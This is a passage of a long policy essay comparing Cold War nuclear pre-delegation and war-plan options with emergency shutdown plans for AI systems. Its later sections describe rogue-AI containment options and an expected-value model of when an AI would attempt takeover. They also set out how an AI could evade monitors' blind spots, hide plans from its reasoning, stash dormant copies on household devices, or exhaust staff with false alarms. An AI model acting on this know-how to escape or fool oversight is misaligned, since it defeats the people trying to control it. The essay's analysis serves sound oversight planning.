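Kennedy "tacitly reaffirmed" the instructions, according to the National Security Archive. Ellsberg says he kept them because he did not want to reverse the decision of the "great commander" who had preceded him. This is believable, since Eisenhower had led the Allied armies in Europe and Kennedy had been a junior naval officer, but no published paper records Kennedy's reasons. Cancelling the instructions would also have left nobody to order a reply if Washington was destroyed.

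Secrecy made it easier to leave the pre-delegation instructions alone, because hardly anyone outside the government knew enough to object. When Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican candidate, spoke about pre-delegation, President Johnson denied that the authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

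### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, officers worked around a launch safeguard without anyone granting new authority. The Air Force put the first Minuteman missiles on alert in Montana before it had finished their control system. The design required two launch control centres to agree before a missile could fire, but only one was ready. Officers improvised a way to launch from one centre, along with makeshift safety procedures to replace the missing check, as Scott Sagan describes in his study of nuclear accidents.

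The Soviet arrangements in Cuba are harder to establish. Ellsberg told Davies that the Soviet leadership had authorised its local commanders to use nuclear weapons before Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, and that Americans learned of this only decades later. But in a declassified telegram of 27 October, Moscow ordered the commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without its approval. If he had received advance authority, this order withdrew it.

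Secret authority also did not deter the Americans who wanted to attack. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a history of Paul Nitze's career, concludes that the military action Nitze favoured would have led to the Soviets using nuclear weapons against American forces in Cuba. Nitze did not know this when he recommended the action.

On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In Ellsberg's account, the captain and his second in command thought they were under attack and decided to fire it. Their agreement would normally have been enough, but a commodore who outranked the captain was on board, and he refused to agree. Accounts by former Soviet submariners differ on how close the captain came to firing. If Ellsberg's version is right, the rule requiring agreement stopped the officers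 from firing the torpedo only because this submarine happened to carry an extra senior officer.

### The "Furtherance" orders

By 1964 the American instructions were code-named Furtherance. Johnson discussed them with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March, and a military aide's notes of the meeting suggest confusion about who could replace the president. Commanders who could not reach him were to turn to the vice president, and if there was none, the defence secretary would have "the power". There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, infers that Johnson's advisers thought the authority belonged to the president and the defence secretary, regardless of the order of succession.

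On 14 October 1968 Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara as defence secretary, described the pre-delegation orders to Johnson. If the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, commanders were to launch "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was small or an accident.

Clifford recommended three changes, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968).

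| | Earlier orders | Orders after October 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Target and size of the nuclear reply | A full response against both countries | A response against either country, which could be limited |
| Reply to a conventional attack | Nuclear | Conventional |
| Paperwork | One document | Two documents |

The extra document summarised American agreements with foreign governments about nuclear weapons, which had worried Dulles ten years earlier. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the revision essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

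Burr reads the earlier orders as requiring an all-out nuclear reply even to a conventional attack. The notes are less clear, because Clifford said the reply would be nuclear but not how large it would be. His description also doesn't match the summary Bundy gave Johnson in 1964. Bundy named only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, and said that commanders answering an assault on forces abroad could not strike Soviet territory. Officials discussed the instructions repeatedly between 1965 and 1967, so the orders may have changed. If they had not, Johnson had approved them without a full account of what they would do, and hundreds of millions of people in China could have died in retaliation for an attack their government had not made.

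Burr attributes the revision to the Soviet Union's ability, by then, to devastate the United States in reply to an all-out strike. A general acting alone therefore needed a way to respond that would not invite such a reply. The delay is harder to explain. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, had objected to the first SIOP because it would attack China even if China had done nothing. The 1963 version of the plan let the president spare individual countries, but the emergency orders apparently gave commanders no such instruction for another five years. In 1967, NATO also moved away from automatic nuclear retaliation for conventional attacks.

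The orders may have become outdated because the few people who could read them had little reason to revisit them. Gruetzemacher's suggestion that responders might default to the most extreme shutdown if no directives arrive could go wrong in the same way. A shutdown rule written when few hospitals used AI would become more dangerous as more hospitals came to depend on AI, even if the rule itself didn't change.

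The new instructions also covered cases in which a commander was dead or out of reach. Four commanders, including the head of the Pacific Command, received written arrangements for passing on their "personal authority". By late 1968, the rules explicitly allowed someone below the top commander to hold the power, at least in an emergency. The available papers do not show whether President Nixon kept the revised orders.

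### Why the authority ended

Presidents then reduced the advance authority further, mostly in secret, until the last known formal grant, for air defence, ended in 1992. Ending an officer's authority does not remove the physical ability to launch. In 1948, when atomic bombs had no locks, President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Decades later, missile submarine crews could still physically fire their weapons without a code from outside.

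Knight-Boyle reports that the Pentagon finished installing coded locks on submarine missiles in 1997, but cites a Pentagon report from February 1995, so 1997 may be the planned date. Either way, the crews seem to have remained able to launch on their own for some years after the last formal grant of authority ended.

General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Knight-Boyle adds that better communications, warning and readiness helped make the change possible. These explanations are compatible. Advance authority is useful only if the president might be unreachable, so its benefit shrank as communications improved. A risk that officials had once accepted could then outweigh the benefit, even if the risk had not grown.

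The events of 1968 fit Kehler's explanation better. Clifford and Rostow wanted to change the orders because they were dangerous, and neither mentioned better communications in the recorded discussion. In the Pacific, according to Ellsberg, communications improved but "the delegations never changed".

Better communications could end the daily failures in the Pacific but not the other original problem, the threat of decapitation. From the Carter and Reagan years onwards, the government made elaborate plans to keep a lawful successor alive and in contact with the forces. Those plans may have replaced the generals' authority by ensuring a civilian would be left to give the order.

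The air defence authority lasted longest, probably because it was the least dangerous. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, so giving up the authority carried little risk.

### What a record without misuse can show

No commander is known to have used a nuclear weapon without permission. But no attack ever cut a president off from commanders, so they never had to follow the instructions for retaliating in that situation.

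The daily communication failures in the Pacific are the nearest thing to a test. If they continued for five years, officers were unable to reach Washington about 1,800 times and never launched. The chance of a launch each time was therefore probably no higher than one in 600. But at one failure a day, that chance would still produce a launch about every 20 months, so the record does not rule out an unacceptable risk. Most of the failures also came on calm days, when officers had good reason to blame the radio, whereas an officer who lost contact during the Cuban missile crisis might have suspected an attack.

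It is also unclear whether the practice has ended. Knight-Boyle concludes that the government eliminated it entirely. Ellsberg was almost certain that every president since Eisenhower had continued it, though he thought some authority might have gone to a civilian outside Washington. Kehler would have known whether he held such authority, which supports Knight-Boyle's conclusion, but he would also have had to keep it secret. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation survived in some form.

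Many of the papers that could settle these questions remain closed or heavily censored. Burr found that reviewers had even blacked out a paragraph that the government had already released in the late 1990s. It opened an October 1968 cable to the commanders and concerned the president's control over carrying out the nuclear war plan.

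## Whether ready-made options help the person who decides

Until 1968, commanders had orders to strike both the Soviet Union and China. Officials had years of peacetime to think about those orders, and the orders were still terrible. The pre-planned options in the president's briefcase raise the same worry. They save a president from inventing a nuclear strike in a few minutes, but the president then chooses among options that other people devised earlier, for a war they could only imagine.

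### How a strike option gets written

Planning begins with a secret document in which the president sets out what nuclear weapons should achieve. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, described it to Knight-Boyle as the president saying, "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." A new president can keep the existing document or ask for a new one. Staff from the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department help draft the new version.

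The defence secretary then sets priorities and tells the planners which forces they will have available, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns this into instructions for the commands. Once the planners have matched weapons to targets, the chairman, the defence secretary and their staffs review the finished options and brief the president. The options then go into the Black Book, and Strategic Command keeps them up to date.

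Lawyers take part throughout the planning, and their work is a good reason to start early. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary, must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not do harm out of proportion to its purpose. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that an option that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if it saved 170 million American ones, but somebody would have to show that it would. Nobody could do that properly in ten minutes. Launch crews can't do it at all, because they receive a coded order with no explanation and have to presume that it is legal.

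A large strike also needs a timetable. Before the first SIOP, the American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific made their own nuclear plans alongside Strategic Air Command's, sometimes for the same targets. The SIOP combined these plans and set routes and arrival times so that American bombs would not destroy American bombers. Staff could not work out such a schedule for a thousand aircraft and missiles while an attack was on its way.

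Writing an option down also lets people criticise it before anyone has to use it. Odom could ask Brzezinski to get the launch-under-attack option withdrawn in 1979 because it was already in the war plan. If a president improvises a strike during a telephone call, only the people on the call can object.

### Fourteen options and one plan

On 13 September 1961 Kennedy heard a briefing on the first SIOP. According to its text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets, narrowed them to 3,729 installations and covered these with 1,060 aiming points.

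The plan's 14 options differed mainly in how long the crews had to prepare. Option 1 used the forces already on alert, which were 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Each later option added forces that needed more time, up to Option 14, with 2,244 bombers and missiles and 3,267 weapons. Even the smallest attack used just over half as many weapons as the largest.

Kennedy had a few other choices. He could spare targets in Soviet satellite countries, except for their defences, and he could order the forces not to attack cities directly. The briefers advised against holding anything back. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", with later waves relying on the damage done by earlier ones, and any weapons held back might not survive. Staff could not quickly rework the plan once the order was given. The briefers also doubted that Soviet leaders would recognise a strike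 on military targets as limited, because many of those targets were near cities and fallout would spread.

The Joint Chiefs had estimated in June that the full plan would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half its population, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

By then the plan was already a poor fit for the crisis Kennedy was facing over Berlin. Eight days before the briefing, a memorandum on *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (White House, 1961) pointed out that planners had prepared the SIOP well before that crisis, and that its two basic concepts might not suit the situation. The plan had been in effect for less than five months.

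The briefers said the response would have to be simple after a surprise attack had wrecked communications and command posts, and that too many options would "contribute to confusion". Their fear was reasonable, and Carter later had trouble with a long list of options. But having so few options left a president who wanted a small response with nothing to order.

### The slow arrival of smaller options

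The Kennedy administration replaced the 14 options with five, which let a president choose between kinds of targets. Three were for striking first, after intelligence that a Soviet attack was imminent, and two were for retaliating. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the number of weapons each would have used in 1971. The smallest would have used about 3,200, nearly twice as many as the smallest option of 1961.

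Nixon received his first briefing on the plan a week after he took office, and a staff member recalled that he was "appalled". Kissinger wondered how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people. He also thought Soviet leaders would not believe a president who threatened to do so over a crisis in Europe or the Middle East, and he asked the Pentagon for "smaller packages".

Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* recounts that the Joint Chiefs resisted limited strike options. They argued that the parts of the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, supported each other and that a small strike would weaken the rest. It would put Soviet forces on alert and might provoke them to attack the American weapons that the larger options needed. An interagency committee under Kissinger worried that small strikes might be "more tempting" to use in a crisis, and found no "reliable evidence" that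 Moscow planned to answer a limited attack with a limited one.

Nixon signed a directive for limited nuclear options on 17 January 1974, the first time a president had tried to give the war planners specific guidelines. In March his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, argued that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender" (*Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

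The planners were slow to carry out the 1974 directive. In mid-1975 Kissinger complained that they had only given Strategic Air Command "some theoretical planning capability", and the SIOP finished in early 1976 still consisted mainly of large attacks. In *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, Brzezinski told Carter that the government had not carried out the directive effectively. He thought that good plans would require repeated contact between the president and the planners. Truly small options came later, and by George W. Bush's presidency, according to Burr, the limited options used between 2 and 120 weapons.

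| War plan | What distinguished the options | Weapons in the smallest option | Weapons in the largest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Mainly how long crews had to prepare | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| 1971 | Kinds of targets, and whether the United States struck first | About 3,200 | About 4,200 |
| 2000s | Size as well as targets | 2 | Secret |

No president has used any of these options, so nobody knows whether small ones would limit a war or make it easier to start. Senators Markey and Merkley's objection to the new Pentagon strategy is much the same as the one Kissinger's committee raised.

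### The launch-under-attack option

The option that entered the SIOP in October 1979 shows how a ready-made response can meet a planner's deadline and still be a bad choice for a president. The review of nuclear targeting under Carter had found that the targets in the existing plans for the silo missiles served no specific objective, and that hitting them would kill so many people that the Soviet Union would probably attack American cities in return. The National Security Archive doubts that the broader launch-under-attack option the review recommended would have killed fewer people, since many Soviet military sites were near cities.

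The actual option was aimed mainly at Soviet silos, as Odom complained. On the timetable worked out earlier, Minutemen launched on warning would have reached those silos at least 45 minutes after the attacking missiles had left. Some silos might still have held reserve missiles. But American intelligence had told Carter that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based force might be ready to launch in about three minutes, so Soviet leaders might have been able to fire the reserve once they saw the Minutemen coming. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, thinks the fastest missiles may not have entered service until the early 1980s, so a strike in 1979 might have caught a few more missiles in their silos.

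Odom could not see what the option would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response", and in the summary of his White House memorandum he wrote that it had "no targeting rationale other than to ensure escalation". That is a little harsh, since the option also included some conventional military targets and may have helped to deter Soviet leaders, who did not know what the missiles would hit. But a president would have to order it after deterrence had failed, when its value would depend only on what the missiles hit.

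Weaver's example of a lawful strike has the same problem. Destroying silos might save millions of Americans, but only if the missiles were still in them. A lawyer reviewing the option in peacetime has to assume how many silos would be empty, and the president probably would not know the number when giving the order.

Choosing one option could also spoil another because of fratricide, the danger that American warheads would destroy each other. The Joint Chiefs had warned of this when they resisted small strikes. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the "Football" That Follows the President Everywhere* quotes Colonel Buzz Patterson, the former aide who compared the modern list to a diner menu, as saying that using it was like picking "one out of Column A and two out of Column B". Combining options was less simple in 1979, when a president who launched under attack might have lost much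 of the next strike.

During the 1980s the planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option to meet the war plan's objectives, which changed it from a "selective" attack to a "major" one. A single timetable for all three forces may have reduced the danger that American warheads would destroy one another. But the change made the option less suitable for a president with a few minutes to save the Minuteman missiles, because it also used submarine missiles that could have waited for weeks.

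### What a short list does to the person choosing

For years the planners also had to guess what a president would want to know. The director of the Joint Staff told Odom in 1977 that Nixon had avoided the subject and that Ford was "hardly enthusiastic". White House staff later wrote that the planners had produced a thick "Decision Handbook" "without a single clue from the President".

On 6 October 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a simulated missile attack, over a secure telephone line. The Pentagon chose an attack by land-based missiles to leave time for discussion. It told him he would have 17 minutes' warning of such an attack, and a little over five if the missiles came from submarines. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, recalled that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he didn't know.

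Carter also found the handbook too complicated and wanted a "more succinct checklist". The Pentagon prepared a simpler version within weeks. On 28 November he went through the procedures again with his senior officials, and wrote in his diary that it was "unbelievable" no president had done so before. As far as the records show, he questioned how the handbook presented the options but not what they would hit. Two years later Odom found that the targets were also a serious problem, which simplifying the handbook would not have fixed.

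A short list also leaves things out, so the president depends on whoever explains it. Bruce Blair said a source had described the summary written for Carter as "virtually a cartoon version", according to The New York Sun's *The Ubiquitous Football-Carriers, Hiding in Plain Sight*. After an exercise in June 1977, the Joint Staff doubted whether the duty officers running the conference could answer questions about the consequences of each option.

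Blair's main worry was that the procedure hurries a president towards launching. The briefing papers for Carter's exercise give this some support. They described three responses to a surprise missile attack, all of them strikes. At least two were "major" options that probably involved hundreds of warheads, and possibly well over a thousand. The plan also had five smaller options, but those were for a crisis that built up gradually, when a president would have more time to think.

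As Knight-Boyle points out, a president can always reject every option on the list and wait for the warheads to land. But someone with a list of strikes, a general explaining them and only minutes to decide might easily feel that they have to pick one. Reagan later recalled wondering "how much planning or reason could be applied in such a crisis".

Defenders of the list of options can fairly argue that the missiles cause most of the time pressure. Without a list, the president would have to spend the same few minutes asking what was possible. But a list doesn't make a doubtful warning any more certain. After the false radar report of 3 October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the president on the line at once. But they would have had only "uncertain data", which could not support a confident decision.

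### Writing a new option during a crisis

If nothing in the Black Book suits the situation, the president can ask for a new strike option to be written during the crisis, which Strategic Command calls adaptive planning. In 1961 the staff could not have done this in time. In 1977 Odom thought preparing sets of limited options was a "useful staff exercise" but did not expect presidents to choose from them. He thought it mattered more how fast the staff could prepare a small strike once a president had explained the political aim.

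In *Follow-up Actions on Your SAC/NORAD Trip*, Odom (1978) still listed "SIOP rigidities" and the limited work on flexible planning among the main points from Brzezinski's visit to the commands. Carter's 1980 directive required both pre-planned options and the ability to write new plans on "short notice", a combination the National Security Archive calls a bureaucratic compromise. Odom saw little value in the huge attack options, but Strategic Air Command's leaders considered them essential.

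A small strike is feasible today. When Kehler ran Strategic Command, he sometimes gathered his staff to work through a scenario that was not in their guidance. He was thinking of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which people had called a failure of imagination. He agreed, but also blamed planners for being comfortable preparing for what they expected. He told Knight-Boyle that planners would never get it entirely right, so they had to train themselves to react when they got it wrong.

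The military still cannot plan a large new strike during a crisis, and even a small plan needs an expedited legal review by lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. The people who do this work also need to survive. A Pentagon study for Kissinger from around 1970 found that the United States had a "good capability" to carry out a pre-planned attack, but that its command centres were neither survivable nor capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

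Adaptive planning helps most in a regional war or a slowly worsening crisis, because the president has hours or days to decide. It can't help a president who has only a few minutes and must either choose a ready-made option or wait.

### What this implies for written AI plans

Companies and governments writing response plans for AI emergencies could repeat several of these mistakes. Cutting power to a data centre would achieve little if the AI system had already copied itself to other computers, just as striking an empty silo would. For each option, planners should work out where the system is likely to be by the time staff carry it out. They should also check whether one response would make the next one harder. For example, engineers who start by cutting off a network may lose the connection they need to find copies of the system or shut down machines outside that network.

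The plan needs a current list of every running version of a model, the people who can switch each one off, and the customers who depend on it. In July 2026 OpenAI took six more days to shut down a version its staff had missed, and a complete list might have prevented the delay. Staff should update the list whenever the company releases a model, moves it to new computers or signs up a customer such as a hospital, not just once a year.

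An old plan may also be unlawful. During the Cold War the government kept emergency directives ready for presidents to issue in a nuclear war. The Carter White House found that nobody had updated them for years, and officials doubted whether some were legal.

Lawyers should check an AI plan before anyone needs it, and engineers should test that each shutdown works. The person who will have to choose should take part in a drill, as Carter did, while the staff can still rewrite the list of options. Someone outside the group that wrote the list should be able to object and get an answer from the person who will choose. Odom's criticisms were good but probably got no further than Brzezinski. American law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of the president's nuclear guidance. AI companies could publish something similar, leaving out details that would help an attacker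 or an AI system evade the plan.

Staff also need practice at emergencies the plan doesn't cover. They can probably improvise a small response, such as cutting off one system's internet access. But stopping related systems at several companies at once would require agreements and contacts that nobody could arrange in an hour.

The list of options should include doing nothing, with an estimate of the harm likely in the next hour and a time to decide again. This matters little for pausing a single test, where stopping by default makes sense, but an official whose only options would cut off a network that hospitals use may feel obliged to choose one. The entry for doing nothing should say what staff can do in the meantime, such as saving activity records, limiting what the system may do and warning the hospitals.

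## Where the comparison between missiles and AI holds and where it fails

People who write about AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that replacing nuclear weapons with "AI" in a short history of the Cold War would give a similarly tumultuous story. They concede that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, but they chose this one partly because AI researchers already know its basic ideas.

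The comparison is convenient, but it doesn't show that a good rule for launching missiles is also a good rule for shutting down an AI system. The most important difference is that people can often reverse a shutdown but not a missile launch.

### Undoing a mistake

In 1960 the National Security Council's planners thought it "questionable" that the United States would launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone, according to the National Security Archive. Reagan's 1981 directive made a similar distinction between bombers and missiles.

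Pausing an AI system, like sending up bombers, can be reversed. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have officials consider mild steps too, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Because the company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could switch the system on again.

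Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI checked its paused research jobs one by one before letting them resume. About four weeks later, a significant number were still waiting for more secure systems. But a pause for a false alarm could end as soon as staff explained the alarm.

More seriously, reversing an action doesn't always reverse the harm. If officials cut off a network that hospitals use, engineers can reconnect it the next morning, but they can't help a patient who died overnight. The most severe responses Gruetzemacher describes, such as shutting down the electricity supply, resemble a missile launch for this reason, even though somebody could turn the power back on.

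Vermeer's (2025) RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the American government and large numbers of people. It examines three responses that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

The first was to shut down the internet. One way would be to attack the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Because many other computers keep copies of the records, most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. But an AI system could store the numerical addresses and connect without the names.

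Another way would be to disconnect the internet physically. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but that nobody could disconnect everything in time. Any shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the internet.

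The second response was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then the effect is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength. The computers in a data centre might survive while the power grid that people depend on failed.

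The third response was to release another AI to fight the first. A program could spread and use up computing power so that the rogue system had less, or it could hunt down the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two responses, though highly speculative. He suggests building an off switch into the spreading program, but notes that the rogue system might find the switch and use it. Bombers had a milder form of this weakness, since an enemy who could forge a recall order could have turned them back.

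The table grades the responses from mildest to most extreme. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or one evaluation | Some lost work | Yes, quickly |
| Pause much of a company's research | Days or weeks of delay | Yes, but perhaps slowly |
| Cut off a data centre or part of a network | Disruption for everyone who relies on it | They can reconnect it, but some harm may be permanent |
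| Shut down the root servers | Little at first, then most website names stop working | Probably, if they act within hours |
| Disconnect the main exchange points and cables | Severe damage to finance, transport and public services | Slowly, especially if they used explosives |
| Release an AI to hunt the rogue one | A second system that may escape control | Only if its off switch works |
| Explode nuclear weapons in space | Wrecked power grids and possibly a nuclear war | No |

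Acting on the first warning makes more sense for the responses at the top of the table, as it did with the bombers, while waiting for proof makes more sense for those at the bottom, the last of which is an actual nuclear launch. Vermeer warns that without communication and credible signals beforehand, other countries would see "a preemptive nuclear strike". Russia's doctrine permits launch on warning, so it could mistake a launch made in response to an AI emergency for an attack and fire its own missiles.

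One argument for acting quickly in AI emergencies also has no close nuclear equivalent. A president who rides out an attack still has the submarines and can retaliate nearly as well the next day. A company that waits while an AI system copies itself to other computers may lose its mild options, because pausing one evaluation would no longer stop the system. Vermeer notes that when officials can identify specific targets, less damaging responses, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better. Acting early on weak evidence can therefore be the cautious choice, provided the action is from the top of the table.

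### Deterring an AI system

Launch on warning was supposed to be useful even if no one launched, because a Soviet planner who feared that his warheads would hit empty silos might not attack. If preparing a shutdown could deter an AI system in the same way, companies would have a reason to do it even if the shutdown was unlikely to work perfectly.

Gruetzemacher recognises that deterring an AI system requires a credible threat. A system could expect leaders to hesitate before shutting down infrastructure that keeps people alive, so the stockpiles and backup power he proposes would also make the threat more believable. In an accidental emergency, no system is trying to escape, so there is nothing to deter.

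Whether preparations deter an AI system also depends on how much the system values continuing to obey. As a simple model, suppose it values taking control at 1, being shut down for trying at 0, and continuing to obey at some number r between them. Trying has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is greater than r. If preparations cut that chance from 50% to 10%, they would deter a system whose r was 0.2, but not one whose r was 0.05.

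A system that expected its developers to replace it soon might have a very low r. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system might take significant risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a related case in which an AI system flees because it can't be sure that a successor it designed would share its goals. Soviet leaders were easier to deter than these systems because they risked losing their country.

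In the model, making a shutdown reversible also makes it a weaker threat. If the company preserves the weights of a system it has shut down, the system might value being caught at more than 0, since somebody could switch it on again. If that value rises to 0.1, a system with an r of 0.2 would need only about an 11% chance of success to try, instead of 20%. Preserving the weights is still the right policy, because it lets people correct a mistake and study what happened.

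All of this assumes that the system knows about the shutdown, believes it would happen and compares outcomes in roughly this way. There is little evidence that today's systems do. One of the agents in the July break-in held back for a time, but it did so because it lacked permission, not to avoid a shutdown.

AI developers can retrain a model and decide what it has access to, while American planners had no such control over Soviet leaders. Companies should therefore judge a shutdown plan mainly by the damage it would stop. Deterrence, the largest benefit that supporters claimed for launch on warning, may be close to zero here, which weakens the case for any rule that accepts a high risk of disastrous false alarms.

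### Deterring other governments

Most recent writing on nuclear lessons for AI is about governments deterring each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a counterpart to mutual assured destruction called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage every country from trying. Fujimoto and Benz use this as a prominent example of arms control for military AI.

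*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the proposal. It argues that the threat isn't believable because neither side could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, there is "no obvious threshold" for an attack, and a country that expected sabotage might race to finish first.

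The point about targets is not decisive, because a cyberattack on one crucial project might be enough. The point about the threshold is stronger. Officials who debated launch on warning at least agreed that they were looking for a large number of missiles in flight. A government watching a rival's AI research would have to decide which improvement crossed the threshold, and a mistake could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

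Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it doesn't have to win the AI race or slow it down. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack are justified in a similar way, because they let leaders wait before responding. The argument suits a contest between governments better than an escaped AI system, which may get harder to stop each day that officials wait. But infrastructure that can withstand a rival's attack could probably also withstand an emergency shutdown.

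### An opponent who learns the plan

An AI system may be able to avoid an alarm just by behaving differently, whereas Soviet planners could not have hidden a thousand hot rocket engines from American satellites, even if they had known everything about the satellites. They could have tried to blind the sensors or kill the president, but either would have been an act of war.

According to Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. If the monitors had missed attacks at random, with a 50% chance each time, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten trials, so they must have had consistent blind spots. Checking again with the same monitor wouldn't help, and an AI system that learned where the blind spots were could use them to avoid being caught. METR, a nonprofit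 that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

A company can accidentally teach a model to avoid setting off the alarm. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a forbidden plan, it may learn to leave the plan out. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make this less likely.

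An opponent might also set off the alarm on purpose. Someone faking a missile attack on the United States would have to want a nuclear war, but plenty of people might benefit from shutting down a company's AI system, including criminals, hostile governments and competitors. Gruetzemacher's rule that tampering with a circuit breaker should disconnect the system sensibly protects against an AI that attacks its own off switch, but it also lets an outsider cause a shutdown by tampering. An AI system could also raise dozens of false alarms until tired staff stopped responding, and then act.

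Responders also have to hide their plans for ending the emergency. Gruetzemacher describes an AI system that saves copies of itself on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and activates the copies when it finds reports that officials are relaxing the restrictions. Missile officers did not have this problem, because a destroyed warhead cannot come back.

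These problems count against relying on one fixed trigger, but not against deciding in advance who may act. A company could publish who has the authority to stop a system and what happens afterwards, while keeping its detection methods confidential and changing them often. Someone who didn't write the confidential parts would have to review them. A shutdown that would hurt many people shouldn't depend on one alarm that an outsider could set off.

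### Who decides

A nuclear launch needs only one president's decision, and the officers who carry it out have practised many times. In an AI emergency several companies and governments may each control part of the response, and some of them will be competitors.

Fujimoto and Benz draw on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who pointed out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead the development of AI. Companies competing for an advantage may give too little weight to national interests. They also bear the cost of a pause, while many of the people an AI system might harm are not their customers.

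The events of Friday, 12 June 2026 show what can happen without an agreed procedure. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that day that researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models, citing a national security concern that they didn't define.

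The government imposed export controls that night. In a letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier, and to prevent any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*.

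Ninety minutes is much longer than a missile warning allows, but the officials seem to have used little of it to check the evidence. Several officials told the Inquirer that a document from Amazon explaining the concerns was misleading, and that one of OpenAI's models had the same worrying abilities. Bad relations between the two sides made things worse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that they seemed to "speak in different languages". A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had already threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos.

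The order also had the same fault as the first SIOP, which gave a president no option for a limited strike. Officials used an export law, and their instruction, though aimed at foreigners, cut off Americans too. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials more measures to choose from, but it probably wouldn't have applied, because it requires an incident to have already happened and outside researchers had only found a weakness.

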